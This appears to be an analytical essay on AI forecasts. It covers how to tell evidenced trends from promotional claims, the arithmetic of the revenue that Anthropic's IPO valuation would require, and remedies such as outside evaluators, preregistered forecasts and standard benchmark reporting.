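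Geoffrey Hinton made this kind of mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for difficult cases, and doctors may order more scans when scans cost less. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

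Economic forecasts have not all been too high, though. Almost no outside forecaster would have predicted how fast Anthropic's revenue grew in the year to mid-2026. Companies can buy a lot of AI before it improves their profits, either because they are still learning to use it or because they have overestimated it. Investors can't tell which from sales figures alone. If companies are mostly still learning, the share with higher profits should start to rise, but if they have mostly overestimated AI, they will eventually cut their spending.

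### How much a few famous forecasts can prove

Famous forecasts are a poor sample of forecasts in general, because people remember the boldest ones and journalists return to those that failed amusingly or succeeded spectacularly. Journalists seldom write about a cautious forecast that came true, such as a chip maker's estimate of the next year's output.

The sample is also very small. Four recent forecasts or targets from AI executives and their companies have fairly clear outcomes: Musk's for 2025, Amodei's on code, and OpenAI's on revenue for 2025 and for November 2026. Three of the four missed. Even if these were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The real uncertainty is larger because they weren't chosen at random.

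OpenAI's 2025 revenue shows that AI companies don't always promise more than they deliver, and the olympiad forecasts show that disinterested experts can't be relied on to get AI about right. Neither case shows how often companies deliver what they promise or how often experts get AI wrong.

To measure how often AI forecasts come true, a researcher could collect every dated forecast made in, say, 2027 by the heads of the main AI companies and their best-known critics, and fix the scoring rules before any came due. This would work only if people kept making specific forecasts. Redwood worried that its own criticism of Amodei might discourage them, and made a point of praising executives who make short-term predictions that others can check. An executive who says only that AI will change everything can't be proved wrong, so mocking every precise forecast that fails will leave readers with fewer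 forecasts they can use.

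## How to tell an evidenced trend from a promotional forecast

Investors have to judge a forecast before they can know whether it came true, so they have to look at the evidence behind it. An evidenced trend is a pattern that someone has measured over a stated range, with a published method and a known error. A promotional forecast is a prediction by someone who gains money, customers or staff if people believe it. The two can overlap, because a founder can extend a well-measured trend to sell shares. It is therefore more useful to find where a claim goes beyond its evidence than to label it as one or the other.

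### Six questions

1. Did anyone measure something, and in what unit? Hours and dollars mean the same to everyone, but "intelligence" can stretch to fit almost any result.
2. What range did the measurements cover, and how far past it does the claim go? Cape Fear Advisors quotes Mark Twain on this. Twain took 176 years of data on the shortening of the Mississippi and extended the trend a million years back, which made the river more than a million miles long.
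3. Who took the measurements, and could somebody else repeat them? Besiroglu's team could correct DeepMind's scaling formula only because DeepMind had published charts of its data.
4. Which steps between the measurement and the claim are assumptions? If a claim needs four independent assumptions, each 80% likely to be right, all four hold only 41% of the time.
5. What result would show that the claim is false, and by when? Without a deadline, the speaker can always ask for more time.
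6. What does the speaker gain, and do they say the same thing where a falsehood carries a penalty? This comes last because the other five deal with the claim itself.

### Three claims

The table applies these questions to three claims. METR found that the length of tasks that models complete half the time has been doubling about every four months. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. The verdicts on Amodei's claim are based only on what the public knew when he spoke.

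| | METR's trend | Amodei on code | Anthropic's $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement and unit | Strong: task length in human working time | Partial: a share of code, but not whose | Strong: wages in dollars |
| Range | Strong: covers only models METR tested | Weak: a leap from a few per cent to 90% | Strong for wages, none for AI revenue |
| Repeatable | Partial: public method, some private data | Weak: no published data | Strong: economists can estimate wages |
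| Assumed steps | Few, for test tasks | Many, including how fast programmers adopt AI | Many, if readers take wages as a market |
| Test of failure | Strong: each new model is a test | Strong: a number and a deadline | Weak: no result could refute it as a market |
| Gain and penalty | Partial: some gain in attention, no legal penalty | Weak: large gain, little penalty | Partial: large gain, but legal liability for the wage figure |

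METR's trend summarizes existing models well but is weaker evidence about future ones. The time horizon doubled roughly ten and a half times between GPT-3.5, at 30 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. From there, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven more doublings, and reaching a century of work would take about fourteen, more than in the whole record so far. METR also couldn't check the longest horizons in its usual way, because it can't pay people to attempt tasks that take a century.

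The main strength of Amodei's forecast is that he gave a number and a deadline, since executives' forecasts are usually weakest on specifics. Its weakness is that it went beyond the data, which an investor could have seen in March 2025 without knowing the outcome.

The $40 trillion figure is a sound estimate of wages but not of what AI companies could earn. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* said in August that companies going public had stretched their market estimates "until the number stopped constraining anything".

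Regulators seldom challenge such figures. Dorothy Lund, a securities law professor at Columbia, told Axios that the SEC was very unlikely to challenge SpaceX's $28.5 trillion figure. But in 2024 the agency settled a case with a small biotechnology company that had allegedly misled investors about its market and sales prospects.

### The revenue a valuation requires

Investors can work out how much a company has to earn by using its share price, but not by using a market figure. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) do this for Anthropic in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*. Jared Bernstein chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings is the Stanford economist who called SpaceX's market figure "farcical".

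They assume that investors want a return of 10% a year until 2031, so the company's value has to grow by a factor of 1.1^5, or about 1.61. They divide the result by 21.3, which is what investors currently pay for each dollar of expected yearly profit at large US technology companies. That gives the profit Anthropic would need. They then divide by 0.237, the share of revenue left as profit if the company keeps 30% before tax and pays 21% of that in tax:

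revenue needed = valuation × 1.1^5 / (21.3 × 0.237)

A valuation of $1.5 trillion grows to $2.42 trillion, which requires annual profit of $113 billion and annual revenue of about $479 billion. A valuation of $2 trillion requires annual revenue of about $638 billion. In both cases, the revenue needed is about 32% of today's valuation.

Bernstein and Cummings print a different answer, $519 billion. Their stated inputs produce that number only from a starting value of about $1.63 trillion. That is within the $1.5–2 trillion they say Anthropic was seeking, but their headline and their later example both use $2 trillion. In the example, they give half the required revenue as $251 billion, which implies a total of $502 billion. Starting from $2 trillion and leaving out the tax gives $504 billion, so they may have forgotten the tax in the example, though the match could be a coincidence. If they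 meant to start from $2 trillion, the printed $519 billion understates their own case.

The starting valuation also depends on how many shares are counted. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day. At that price, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a value of $1.3 trillion, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) gives $1.75 trillion. Dividing each valuation by the price gives 13.4 billion and 18 billion shares, so the higher count probably includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. A buyer should use the higher count, because the future holders of those shares will also have a claim on the profits.

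The table compares the required revenue with Anthropic's current rate of $68 billion a year. The last column changes only the assumed profit margin, from 30% to 23.9%, the median for large US technology companies.

| Starting valuation | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth needed per year | Revenue needed at a 23.9% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion (first close, fewer shares) | $415 billion | 44% | $521 billion |
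| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $479 billion | 48% | $601 billion |
| $1.75 trillion (first close, more shares) | $558 billion | 52% | $701 billion |
| $2 trillion | $638 billion | 56% | $801 billion |

Anthropic would have to grow 48% a year for five years, by which time it would be earning about $40 billion a year more than Google does now. That rate may sound modest because the company grew 47% in its latest quarter alone.

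The 30% margin is an optimistic assumption for Anthropic. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its adjusted operating margin at 15%, down from 19% the quarter before, even without counting the cost of paying staff in shares. If the margin stayed at 15%, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require $957 billion of revenue. Anthropic expects cheaper long-term computing contracts to improve the margin. However, its price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, and further cuts would lower the margin.

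But the multiple of 21.3 may be too low. If Anthropic were still growing quickly in 2031, investors might pay 30 times its profit, and $340 billion of revenue would then be enough to justify the offer price.

Forecasts based on share prices are also volatile. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, according to ABC News. By this method, the revenue it needed in 2031 rose from $479 billion to $641 billion that morning, then fell to $558 billion by the close. Investors probably didn't learn enough about 2031 in one day to justify such large changes.

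New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, made a gloomier calculation. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports the firm's finding that a $2 trillion valuation requires $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035. New Constructs assumed growth of 56% a year from 2028, so its path passes through about $610 billion in 2031, close to the $638 billion above. The two calculations differ mainly because New Constructs assumed that Anthropic would keep only 10% of its revenue after tax, so revenue has to keep growing at the same rate for another four years.

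New Constructs also said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. In that scenario, Anthropic still earns $89 billion after tax in 2035, about as much as Meta earned in the past year. With a return of 10% a year, $144 billion would grow to about $340 billion by then, less than four times that year's profit. Heavy spending on data centres could explain some of the low valuation. Even so, the firm's statement that "we don’t think Anthropic has a viable business" is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which Anthropic becomes as profitable as Meta.

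Anthropic's own target is more optimistic than any row in the table. *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the company expects $200 billion in 2028, while the $2 trillion row requires only about $167 billion by that autumn. The date is the most important part of the forecast for an investor. Fortune reported a similar figure for the end of the decade, and revenue of $200 billion in 2030 would be too low for every row.

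Cape Fear Advisors starts with its two forecasts of Anthropic's revenue next year and calculates the return over ten years for a buyer who pays $2 trillion for the company. If the higher forecast of $193 billion is right and Anthropic then grows at the pace of Alphabet's best decade, the buyer earns between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. With the lower forecast of $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. Most of the difference therefore depends on one year's revenue, which investors will be able to check by early 2028.

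The same kind of arithmetic works for the whole industry. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several estimates of what companies must earn to justify their spending on AI. The estimates range from $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion in extra revenue a year by 2030, five or six times what the companies make now. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but each estimate depends on judgments about how fast chips wear out and what return investors should expect, and the estimates could all be wrong if the analysts share a mistaken judgment.

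### What strict scepticism would miss

None of the six questions can show that a claim is false. Anthropic gains if investors accept a revenue figure of $200 billion, and New Constructs gains subscribers if they accept a valuation of $144 billion, so we can't tell from their motives which is closer to the truth.

Insiders can also have good reasons for a claim that does badly on almost every question. For example, an executive may have watched an unreleased model do work that no public model can do. It is fair to call such a claim "unsupported in public" and to give it more credit if a named outsider has seen the data and can say what it supports.

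It is also a mistake to replace an unsupported forecast with a forecast of no change. Suppose a sceptic had dismissed Amodei's 90% and predicted that Claude's share of Anthropic's code would stay at about 3%. Measured against Redwood Research's estimate of about half, Amodei was off by about 40 percentage points and the sceptic by about 47. Someone who had expected a fast but slower rise would have beaten both. (Outside Anthropic, the sceptic would have done much better.)

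A reader who rejects a forecast still needs one of their own. A reasonable starting point is the last measured trend, with a wide margin for surprises in both directions. For example, someone in 2025 who insisted on a published trend before expecting AI to settle famous mathematical problems would have been wrong within a year.

Companies can also learn to give good answers that contain no useful information. A forecast that a model will gain two points on a named benchmark by June has a unit, a range and a deadline, but it may be irrelevant to whether anyone will buy the product.

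### Proposed remedies

Outside evaluators are the best way to check claims that rest on private data. They can see results that a company won't publish, and they may find that it has overstated or understated its progress. METR, for example, said Anthropic had understated its progress. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, but that other measures to pace AI development have to cover the whole industry.

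Evaluators depend on the company for access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the company also paid them, they would have a reason to please it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A levy on share sales would avoid this conflict of interest by letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's offering would have raised $81 million for testing.

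Preregistration would help more with forecasts. Medical researchers now have to register most large trials in advance and say which outcome they will measure, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large US-funded trials on heart disease. Of those published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

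An AI company could do the same by filing its main forecasts with a date, exact wording and a probability, then scoring all of them and publishing the result before it next raised money. Executives would probably forecast low to beat their own numbers, as many listed companies do with quarterly profits. Scoring by accuracy would discourage that, since a forecast that is too low also loses points.

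Getting companies to register specific forecasts is harder, because vague ones are safer. Legislators could protect forecasts that a company registers in advance, but they would have to exclude any the company knew to be baseless.

Standard reporting of test results would be cheaper than either of these and could start at once. Next to every advertised score, a company would state:

- how many versions of the model it tested, and whether customers can use the one that got the score
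- how many attempts the model had at each task, and what they cost
- which tasks it left out
- the error range, and who ran the test

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to print "477 of 500 tasks" beside GPT-5's software score, and Meta could not have advertised Llama 4 with a different version's score. A company announcing research results would also have to say how many problems it had tried. OpenAI left that number out when it announced its ten mathematical solutions in August 2026.

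Benchmark operators could enforce most of this by refusing to list incomplete results. That wouldn't prevent developers from training a model for the test, or address the assumptions used to get from a score to a sales forecast, where most of the money is at stake. To make those assumptions visible, a prospectus could list them and include both current revenue and the revenue needed to justify the offer price. The calculation takes four numbers, and buyers could redo it with different values for any of them.

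Shareholders may not be able to insist on better evidence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake that elects the majority of the board. Ordinary investors who think the company exaggerates can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the people making the forecasts. Pressure for better evidence would have to come from the trust, regulators, stock exchanges or the large funds that decide whether to buy.
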